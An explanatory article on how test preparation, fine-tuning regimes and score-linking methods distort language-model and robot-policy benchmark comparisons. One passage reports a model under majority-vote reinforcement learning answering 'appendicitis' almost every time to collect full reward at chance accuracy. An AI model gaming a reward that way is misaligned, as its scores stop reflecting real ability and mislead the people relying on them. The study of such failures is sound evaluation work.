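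Results varied more on five harder benchmarks. Hugging Face had chosen GPQA and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, for a new leaderboard partly because their questions were unlikely to have leaked. Newer models still led on both, but equal training reduced their lead to 0.2 points or less. This is good evidence that models can be prepared for a test even if its questions haven't leaked. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the lead fell by 40% to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. It remained significant on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, where it fell by only 19% to 2.4 points, and on the hardest MATH problems, where it fell by a third.

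The researchers suggest that the training material was a poor match for those two tests. Most of the multiple-choice questions in it had four options, so the models got little practice with letters beyond D. When they randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. However, having fewer options shrinks any difference in knowledge, because guessing accounts for 25% of the score instead of 10%. That alone would reduce a lead of 2.4 points to about

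2.4 × (100 − 25) / (100 − 10) = 2.0 points

Roughly half of the further reduction could be due to the easier test. Newer models may really have been somewhat better at the hardest material.

The method also assumes that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as including practice in its original training, and that there is enough fine-tuning for earlier practice to no longer matter. Older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which supports both assumptions for those benchmarks. Leaked questions could complicate the results, because *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that later fine-tuning can raise or lower test scores depending on how much test material had leaked.

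Finally, the models are small and old by current standards. The newest ones are from June 2024, before reasoning models appeared, and the largest of the newer group has only 20 billion parameters. The study is strong evidence about how to read MMLU and GSM8K scores from 2022 to 2024, but it can't show how much of the progress since then comes from preparation.

### When preparation is a useful ability

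If practice on mathematics problems makes a model better at new ones, a higher GSM8K score correctly reflects that improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept this, and compare such practice to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers did not ban altitude training. Other athletes took it up, and it became a respected way to prepare.

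Whether preparation counts as progress depends on what else it improves. Choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question is of little use outside exams, so MMLU points gained by getting better at it are weak evidence of what a model can do. Working through a mathematics problem is closer to the ability people want, but a model may still have learned only the kind of word problem in the benchmark. Testing it on different kinds of mathematics would show whether the gain carries over.

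Equal training can also hide improvements. For a given amount of training compute, a certain balance between model size and amount of training text is most efficient. Many newer models are smaller and trained on more text than is most efficient, so they should perform somewhat worse for their compute. They still matched the older models after equal training, so something else about them had probably improved. Smaller models are also much cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, a large practical gain that a chart of scores against training compute doesn't show.

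### What this means for estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers often estimate it from benchmark scores, so preparation for the benchmarks can look like better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, and then related that number to compute:

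capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b covers everything else that raises a model's scores. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, which gives

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

or about six times less compute each year. Their range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain.

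Practice on benchmark tasks raises b just as a better algorithm would. Because b appears in an exponent, moderate preparation can change the estimate of progress a lot. For illustration, if half of the annual rise in b came from preparation, the remaining progress would be about 2.4 times a year, and if three quarters did, it would be about 1.6 times. The sixfold reduction that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU can't be used to work out the actual share, because Ho and colleagues used many other benchmarks and more recent models.

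Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that tuning models to benchmarks would make progress look faster than it is, but guesses that the effect is modest because some of the gains carry over to other tasks. Its best guess for total progress, including training after the base model, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

However, this objection applies particularly to some of the evidence for fast progress. One of Epoch's examples is that gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU despite using the same amount of training compute, which implies progress of two to five times a year. But GPT-3 was a base model, while OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to answer questions. Some of the difference on MMLU could therefore come from practice with the format.

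Much higher estimates have the same problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that progress between 2023 and 2025 was a factor of 16 to 60 per year, compared with about 3 in an earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023. The higher estimate includes training done after the base model is built, which is often where developers improve benchmark performance most directly. That training also produced reasoning models, so test preparation can't explain the whole difference.

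The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. Epoch argues that much of it comes from better data, including synthetic data aimed at tasks that developers want models to do well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that newer model families may get more from their compute mainly by training on the test task. Both could be describing the same training data. Its benefits belong in an estimate of progress if they extend well beyond the benchmarks; otherwise, the estimate will overstate how well models do on other tasks.

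*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring progress without benchmarks. It compares how well small models trained with older and newer methods predict text, which practice with multiple-choice questions barely affects. According to Epoch AI, the results imply progress of about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. Most of it came from a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and training text, both of which help more as compute grows. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure depends on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. They also left out gains from better data and later training, so subtracting 2.2 from a benchmark-based estimate would not show how much of that estimate came from preparation.

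## Does giving every model the same training make scores comparable?

If unequal preparation distorts benchmark scores, one remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same material before the test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares the problem to an exam in which a weaker student who has crammed can beat a better one who has not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the remedy to 56 models to find out how much of the newer models' lead came from practice. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) developed it into a general method for comparing models and tested it on 24 benchmarks.

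### How train-before-test works

Zhang and colleagues chose benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, most of them multiple-choice. They took 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and included both base and instruction-tuned versions. For each benchmark, they did the following:

1. They set aside separate training, validation and test questions, with at most 50,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for the test.
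2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on the training questions with LoRA, going through the data five times. They repeated this at three learning rates.
3. They kept the version of each model that did best on the validation questions. If training had not improved a model, they used its original score.
4. They tested the models on the test questions, with no examples in the prompt, and ranked them.

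The researchers ended up with 1,464 fine-tuned models (61 × 24), chosen from at least three times as many training runs. They also ranked the original models by evaluating them directly.

### Do the rankings agree?

To compare the rankings from two benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of models both benchmarks put in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

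Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Two of the three pairs (A and B, A and C) are in the same order in both rankings, and one pair (B and C) is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

Averaged over all 276 pairs of benchmarks, tau was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after equal training. Without ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2, so that share rose from 76% to 88%. Two typical benchmarks disagreed on the order of about 440 of the 1,830 pairs of models under direct evaluation, and about 220 after equal training.

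Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Both exceptions involved Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. The largest improvement was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Nearly all the others are multiple-choice, so much of the original disagreement probably came from the difference in answer format.

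Random error explains little of the improvement. When the researchers counted statistically insignificant differences between models as ties, agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. Solved examples in the prompt also raised agreement, but by less. With five examples and no fine-tuning, average agreement was 0.61, a little over a third of the way from 0.52 to 0.76.

Zhang and colleagues point out that even similar benchmarks disagree, in reply to the argument that rankings conflict because models have different strengths and that users should therefore look at the benchmark closest to their own task. The two mathematics benchmarks in the study, GSM8K and MathQA, had a tau of only 0.55 under direct evaluation, compared with 0.84 after equal training. Under direct evaluation, someone who needed a model for mathematics could have reached quite different conclusions depending on which benchmark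 they consulted.

Benchmarks rank models more similarly after equal training, but their scores still aren't interchangeable. A score of 80% on one benchmark doesn't mean the same as 80% on another, because one may have harder questions. The Max Planck Institute's essay describes the same pattern in older image-recognition benchmarks, where models kept their order on new datasets but their accuracies changed.

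### What the models differ in after equal training

Equal training also restored a link between benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. Zhang and colleagues measured it in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A model that gave every byte a probability of one half would score 1. The researchers used encyclopedia articles, questions from online forums and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025 and too recent to be in any of the models' training data.

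The average tau between perplexity and benchmark rankings was only 0.48 under direct evaluation, but it rose to 0.74 when the researchers fine-tuned the models before both kinds of test. One would expect the two rankings to agree, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is what it originally learned to do.

For base models, perplexity measured before fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after fine-tuning even better, with a tau of 0.78. This is good evidence that the extra training mostly reveals a ranking that already exists. For instruction-tuned models, tau was 0.51, probably because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The perplexity results exclude the Gemma models because the testing software measured their perplexity incorrectly.

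Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to a table of all the scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. This method finds the one number per model that explains the most variation in the scores, then a second that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first number, or component, explained 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after equal training. The second component's share fell from 13% to 7%. The researchers suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark tables partly reflect which tasks each model had been trained on.

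The first component rises with training compute, so large models beating small ones on every benchmark may explain much of the agreement. An appendix tests this by comparing models only within groups of similar size, each with at least five models.

| Parameters | Direct evaluation | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
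| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training improved agreement between benchmarks in every group, but agreement reached only 0.28 among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At that level, two benchmarks would put about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings, so one benchmark is still a poor substitute for another. This result matters more than the overall average to people choosing a model, since they often have a fixed budget and compare models of about the same size.

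The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look better than it is. The researchers left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with fine-tuning. They also left out seven of the nine benchmarks that require written answers, because those take longer to run and are too hard for the smallest models. The averages therefore cover mainly multiple-choice benchmarks on which fine-tuning raises most models' scores.

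### When there is no suitable training data

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions. AIME has no official training set (Wang and Heckel, 2026, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*). MMLU does have training material, but most of it is reading comprehension, whereas the test measures knowledge. For a benchmark on medical diagnosis, doctors would have to write the training answers.

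A tester can take training data from elsewhere, but the choice of data affects the score. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Rankings wouldn't change if every model's score shifted by the same amount, but the experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether this happens. The source may also matter less with more training data, such as the roughly 600,000 mathematics problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used.

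### Practising on the test questions without their answers

Wang and Heckel instead let each model practise on the benchmark's own questions while hiding nearly all the answers. Their two-stage method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

In the first, the model works repeatedly on a single question whose answer is known. It writes 32 responses at a time and is rewarded for those with the correct answer. One question can teach the model to reason before answering and to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, though it can't teach much mathematics.

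In the second stage, the model writes 32 responses to each test question. The software has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer as correct. If 20 of the 32 responses to the daps problem end in 40, the software rewards those 20 and not the other 12. If the most common answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake.

This stage builds some of the benefit of majority voting into the weights. A model that would have got a question right by voting becomes more likely to get it right in one attempt. The final score therefore reflects both how well the model learns from its own most frequent answers and how familiar it has become with the task.

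The first stage can be essential. Wang and Heckel tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's history and test results and chooses among four abdominal conditions. When they skipped the first stage, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Giving the same answer every time guarantees a majority, so the model received the full reward even though its accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing.

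On this benchmark, the first stage used four solved cases, one for each condition. With both stages, the small Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen models reached roughly the accuracy of the doctors in an earlier study. Model rankings also became more consistent, with the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rankings rising from 0.58 to 0.91.

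The method also seems more stable than ordinary fine-tuning, since changing the one solved question moved the MATH-500 score by less than 1%. The comparison with the 16% figure isn't quite fair, though, because Wang and Heckel changed the whole dataset to get that figure. Here they changed only one question, and the questions for the second stage stayed almost the same.

### Did reasoning training add any ability?

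Many research groups have further trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already trained heavily on mathematics, to reason. According to their papers, the tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. When Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the tuned versions their two-stage training, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned versions. They conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

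DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so it could learn methods the base model lacked. The other versions learned mostly by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which may do more to increase how often a model gives good answers than to teach it new ones. The experiment limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which probably held back DeepSeek-R1-Distill because it writes long solutions, so its real advantage may be larger.

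The experiment also included a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The tuned version in this table is Oat-Zero-3B.

| Benchmark | Base, as reported | Tuned, as reported | Base, after both stages | Tuned, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.6% | 50.0% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1% | 14.7% | 9.6% | 12.5% |

The base model scored 0.6% because it was hardly answering in an acceptable form. But the tuned model scored lower after the extra training than before it. One likely reason is that the earlier scores come from other researchers' papers, which used different test settings, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. The 27-point gap is also based on published scores, so some of it might have closed if Wang and Heckel had retested all the models under the same conditions without further training.

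Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that putting questions in the official chat format sharply lowered the score of the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had never been trained on that format. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it had without the chat format. This supports Wang and Heckel's view that the base model was better than its reported scores suggested, but it also means that a better prompt might have revealed much of the same ability without training.

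Leaked questions are a more serious problem for the MATH-500 result. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the questions and correctly answered only 2% of the incomplete ones.

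Qwen had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 questions. Its score on this benchmark rose even when Wu and colleagues trained it with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved its score. So the extra training in Wang and Heckel's experiment may have worked partly by helping Qwen models recall answers they had already seen. The tuned versions share the same base model and the same leaked questions. If they can all recall many of the answers, they will get similar scores even if some reason better than others.

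However, leaks can't easily explain all of the result. The gap also shrank on other benchmarks, including a combined set of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Wu and colleagues found no word-for-word recall of the 2025 problems when they showed Qwen the first 60% of each one. The Llama result also suggests that leaks aren't the whole explanation. Wang and Heckel have good evidence that the reported gains exaggerated the difference in reasoning, but the size of the remaining difference is uncertain.

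### Is it fair to train on test questions?

Training on test questions normally invalidates a score. This method gives the model answers only in the first stage, but the model could still adapt to these particular questions in a way that doesn't help with others.

To check, Wang and Heckel randomly split MATH-500 into two halves of 250 questions. They trained several small models on one half and tested them on both. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen half, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both halves. The training had therefore taught them something that applied to the whole benchmark.

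The check has two limits. The researchers used one fifth of the main experiment's learning rate because there were fewer questions, and the lower rate also makes it harder to overfit. Both halves come from MATH-500, so leaked questions would raise the scores on both.

This kind of practice is acceptable for ranking models as long as every model gets it, because they all have the same advantage. Listing the resulting score beside that of a model that had not seen the questions would be misleading. Training on half of a benchmark and reporting only the score on the other half would remove most of the objection, but the test would be smaller and therefore noisier.

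### What equal training can't do

Cost is one obstacle. Wang and Heckel timed three ways of testing Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on GSM8K:

| Method | Training | Testing | Total compared with direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | None | 19 minutes | 1 |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 107 minutes | 19 minutes | 6.6 times |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10 hours | 19 minutes | 32 times |

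Ordinary fine-tuning would have taken less compute with a smaller training set. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving every model the same training can partly make up for the compute it uses, because testers need fewer benchmarks if rankings carry over from one to another. That argument works for models of very different sizes but is weak for models of the same size, whose rankings still often differ between benchmarks.

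Relying on the most common response doesn't suit some tasks. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the most common response doesn't reliably identify one that works. Wang and Heckel also didn't test agents, which take many steps and use tools. Coding and agent tasks are among those on which current models compete most closely.

Giving closed models the same training is even harder, because outsiders need the developer's permission, which is becoming rarer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned one of its models through its self-serve platform lost the option in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model that customers of Amazon's cloud service can fine-tune, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024.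 Outsiders therefore have no practical way to give GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 the same training before comparing them, and can only adjust their published scores statistically.

Zhang and colleagues blame companies that restrict fine-tuning, and they ask the makers of new benchmarks to supply training data. But a developer could reasonably object that equal training hides differences that customers care about, such as how carefully each model was prepared for medical questions.

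Train-before-test measures what a model can achieve after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. It can help people choose a base model to fine-tune, or help a developer decide which of several partly trained models to keep training. In the first version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommended making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking, but in the 2026 version they present it as a complement to direct evaluation. The later position is easier to defend, since a model with great potential may still perform poorly until someone trains it for the task.

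## Can scores from different regimes be placed on one scale?

Outsiders can't give most closed models extra training, but they can try to adjust the published scores. Exam boards do something similar, which psychometricians call linking, when pupils sit different papers. If some pupils took both papers, their marks show how much harder one was, and the board can adjust everyone else's marks by the difference. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li et al., 2025) applies this method to language models. The same models answer several sets of questions, and the researchers shift each set's scale until the models' overall performance matches across all sets.

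Models tested in two regimes can be used to convert scores from one regime to the other. Suppose 20 models have both a zero-shot and a few-shot score on a benchmark, and the few-shot scores are 5 points higher on average. A tester could add 5 points to the score of any model that has only a zero-shot result and list it with the few-shot scores. This works if examples help all models about equally.

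### Where a constant correction fails

In Dwivedi and Soni's news-sorting experiment, two models responded in opposite ways to the same two examples:

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.635 | −0.272 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.866 | +0.341 |

A leaderboard might list the 70B model's score without examples and the 8B model's score with two. On these raw scores, the 70B model leads by 0.04. Adding two examples changes the two models' scores by an average of +0.035. Correcting the 70B model's score by that amount raises it to 0.942 and widens its lead to about 0.08. But with two examples the 70B model actually scored 0.635, which is 0.23 behind the 8B model, so the correction made the comparison worse.

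These two models are an extreme pair, but testing more shared models wouldn't solve the problem. If the gains vary between models with a standard deviation of s, then n shared models give the average gain to within about s/√n. The error for any single model stays at about s however large n is, because its own gain typically lies that far from the average. A constant correction can therefore be good enough for comparing large groups of similar models but unreliable for comparing two of them.

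Percentage points also make scores hard to compare, because a better prompt can add 20 points to a score of 50% but at most 3 to a score of 97%. Statisticians usually work with log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a score of 50% to 73% and a score of 90% to 96%, so the same correction adds fewer percentage points near the top. Item response theory, the standard method for linking exams, uses this scale. It estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer.

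### Adding up a model and its scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, used item response theory to join leaderboards for coding agents. The same agent rarely appears on two leaderboards, but its model or its scaffold often does, so they treated an agent's ability as the sum of a model ability and a scaffold ability. The sum predicts how an untested combination will perform if its model and scaffold each appear somewhere in the data. It also assumes that a scaffold helps every model by the same amount on the log-odds scale.

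*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tests whether the abilities of a model and its scaffold add up. It splits the variation in agents' ability on SWE-bench Verified into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. If the abilities simply added up, the pairing would explain none of the variation.

| Source of variation | All runs | Where models and scaffolds cross |
|---|---|---|
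| Model | 53% | 81% |
| Scaffold | 38% | 14% |
| Particular pairing | 9% | 5% |

The pairing of model and scaffold matters only a little. The bigger problem is that 93 of the 111 models in the first column appear in only one scaffold, so the data can't show whether a high score is due to the model or the scaffold. The second column is more trustworthy because it covers models that ran in several scaffolds and scaffolds that ran several models. The scaffold's share is much smaller in that column.

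Bulut could use the model and scaffold of a run he had left out to predict its score to within 4 to 7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but the scores of leading agents often differ by less.

### The Rosetta Stone model

The capability numbers that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress also come from linking. The researchers linked whole benchmarks, using the average score on each because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their equation is

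score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C_m | Capability of model m, a single number for all benchmarks |
| D_b | Difficulty of benchmark b, the capability at which a model scores 50% |
| α_b | Slope of benchmark b: how quickly scores rise as capability passes D_b |
| σ | An S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 |

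The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same equation. Its scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at GPT-5's level should therefore score

σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966) ≈ 0.72

or 72%. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. If one model has only an ARC-AGI score of 72% and another has only a WeirdML score of 59%, the index rates them as equally capable.

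Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers by looking for the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such a model does little to link the benchmarks.

The equation has no term for the regime. If a better harness raised one model's ARC-AGI score from 50% to 72%, the capability estimated from that score would rise by 4.6 index points, although the model had not changed. The model's other scores would dilute the effect, but not by much if it had only four or five scores in total.

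The scores in the data come from different regimes. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up. The other scores came from leaderboards and developers, which Ho and colleagues note generally don't use the same scaffold for every model.

The same equation could include zero-shot MMLU and few-shot MMLU as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. Separate difficulties would account for an average gain from the examples in the prompt, and separate slopes would let that gain grow or shrink with capability. Neither could account for different gains in two equally capable models.

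### Which of a model's scores should count?

Ho and colleagues kept one score per model and benchmark, taking the highest when a model had results under several settings, such as with and without solved examples. They also left out the many agents built specifically for SWE-bench Verified, because such agents are rarely run on other benchmarks and could make a model look more capable than it generally is.

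The current index follows a similar rule. Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and the company running the model. It combines results only for versions with the same name and release date. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It requires at least four scores per model and corrects for guessing and for known errors in the answer keys.

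Taking each model's best score makes sense for an index of what models can do at their best, but it favours models that people have tested more often. If each score has a random error of 3 points, roughly the noise in a single run of GPQA Diamond, the best of two equally good settings will be 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of five will be 3.5 points too high. Taking the best score also doesn't ensure that models are compared under the same regime, since one model's best score may come from a long search for a good set-up and another's from the only test anyone ran.

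Developers can also choose which results to publish. The index relies on their reports for 14 older benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Epoch AI acknowledges that these scores may be cherry-picked and expects its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect. That helps most with recent models, which have many independent scores.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had prepared their models for particular benchmarks. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that major developers report and from benchmarks that none of them report. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, which is about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that preparation doesn't matter, because the comparison would miss any preparation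 that helps with both sets, such as practice at multiple-choice questions.

Another option is to keep all the scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), treated each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker. This keeps high-effort and low-effort scores separate but leaves fewer scores for each test-taker. Only 6% of the possible combinations had a score, and the average test-taker had about six.

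The Lab also replaced the single capability number with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering benchmarks. The four numbers predicted left-out scores much better than the single number did. But repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family usually improves on the last one. Estimates of current models' skill on the older question-answering benchmarks depend almost entirely on such assumptions. Nobody had run the eight benchmarks that best define this skill on a model released after mid-2024, so no shared models linked them to newer benchmarks.

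A different collection of results gives a similar overall ranking, which is one reason to trust it. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gathered results for 745 agents on 30 benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they kept the scaffold with the highest success rate, then fitted an item response model. For 74 models that also appear in Epoch's index, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 means identical. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The agreement can't show that taking the best score is fair, because both rankings use the best score.

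### Robots fine-tuned for each benchmark

A single number can represent capability only if the benchmark gives equally capable models similar scores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we can't assume this of a benchmark like MMLU when developers have fine-tuned models to different degrees on different data. The problem is more obvious in robotics, where developers often fine-tune a separate copy of a robot's control program, called a policy, for each benchmark.

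Yang, Goh and colleagues tried to allow for this in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (November 30, 2026). They combined 395,092 trials of 44 policies on four benchmarks in which simulated robot arms handle objects. LIBERO and SimplerEnv use one arm, while RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo use two. Most of the trials came from public leaderboards, and the researchers ran 23% themselves. Twenty-five of the policies link the benchmarks because they ran on at least two of them.

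The researchers used results for individual tasks and fitted this equation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (μ + γ − β) / 173.7

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Expected score on a task, from 0 to 1, usually with partial credit for unfinished tasks |
| μ | The policy's general capability, the same on every benchmark |
| γ | The policy's offset: how much better or worse it is in one setting than μ suggests |
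| β | Difficulty of the task |

A setting is a benchmark or one version of it. RoboTwin 2.0, for example, has one setting with tidy scenes and another with randomised ones. The number 173.7 is 400 / ln 10, which puts policies and tasks on the Elo scale used in chess. A policy 400 points above a task has 10 to 1 odds of success and an expected score of 91%, and a gain of about 120 points doubles the odds.

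The offset is what the Rosetta Stone model lacks. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy from February 2025, shows why it matters. The copy fine-tuned for LIBERO succeeds in 97% of trials there, but on RoboDojo the policy almost never succeeds. Its level, μ + γ, is 657 points higher on LIBERO than on RoboDojo. On tasks of equal difficulty, that multiplies its odds of success by

10^(657 / 400) ≈ 44

Yang and colleagues rank policies by general capability, without the offset, which places OpenVLA-OFT 38th of 44. Under a ranking by average level, developers could have raised a policy's position by running it only on its best benchmark.

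The list also includes three language models with no robot training. RoboDojo tested them as agents that control the robot through a fixed harness.

| Rank | Policy | Robot training | Ran on | General capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra | None | RoboDojo | 1953 | 1857–2053 |
| 33 | DeepSeek-Flash | None | RoboDojo | 1490 | 1356–1602 |
| 38 | OpenVLA-OFT | Fine-tuned | LIBERO, RoboDojo | 1366 | 1315–1408 |
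| 39 | GPT-5.5 | None | RoboDojo | 1338 | 1143–1477 |

GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.5 comes from a like-for-like comparison, since both ran on the same benchmark with the same harness. GPT-5.5's position just below OpenVLA-OFT is much less informative. Their intervals overlap, so the true order could easily be reversed. The scale also implies that GPT-5.5 would score about 86% on a typical LIBERO task if its offset there were zero, but the study has no LIBERO results for any of the three language models.

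A single number also doesn't show how the language models' strengths differ from those of the other policies. The language models scored 12 points higher than the scale predicts on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, but 7 points lower on tasks that need precision and 9 points lower on long tasks. For the other policies, these differences stayed below one point. Yang and colleagues say that three agents on one benchmark are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is plausible for models with broad knowledge and no practice at moving an arm.

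### What the robot data can't confirm

For a policy with results on only one benchmark, the data determine the sum μ + γ but not its two parts. GPT-6 Astra's level on RoboDojo is 2038, and nothing in its results shows how much of that is general capability. Yang and colleagues divide the sum by assuming that general capability varies between policies twice as widely as offsets do. In the simplest case, general capability then accounts for

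2² / (2² + 1²) = 80%

of a policy's distance from the average. With the actual data the share is 82%, which gives GPT-6 Astra a general capability of 1953. The researchers chose the width of the offsets by checking how well different values predicted one benchmark from others. Only policies with results on several benchmarks could take part in that check, so the chosen width may not suit language models.

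Another assumption is that copies of a policy fine-tuned for different benchmarks count as one policy. Yang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the copies start from the same base model, and that policies tuned for different benchmarks couldn't be compared without the assumption. The offset absorbs some of the difference between copies. But if one developer tunes carefully for LIBERO and carelessly for RoboDojo, the equation can't separate that effort from the policy's own strengths.

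Comparing benchmarks depends on a further assumption, because the data can't distinguish an easy benchmark from one that everybody prepared well for. Adding 200 points both to every policy's offset on LIBERO and to the difficulty of every LIBERO task leaves every predicted score unchanged, because the equation uses only their difference, γ − β. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that seven well-known policies have an average offset of zero in each setting. Where too few of the seven have useful results, they substitute other policies.

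This choice greatly affects statements about difficulty. RoboDojo's median task is 1,226 points harder than LIBERO's, or about 1,200 times as difficult in terms of odds. If the panel were 200 points better prepared for LIBERO than for RoboDojo, the true difference would be 1,026 points, or a factor of about 370.

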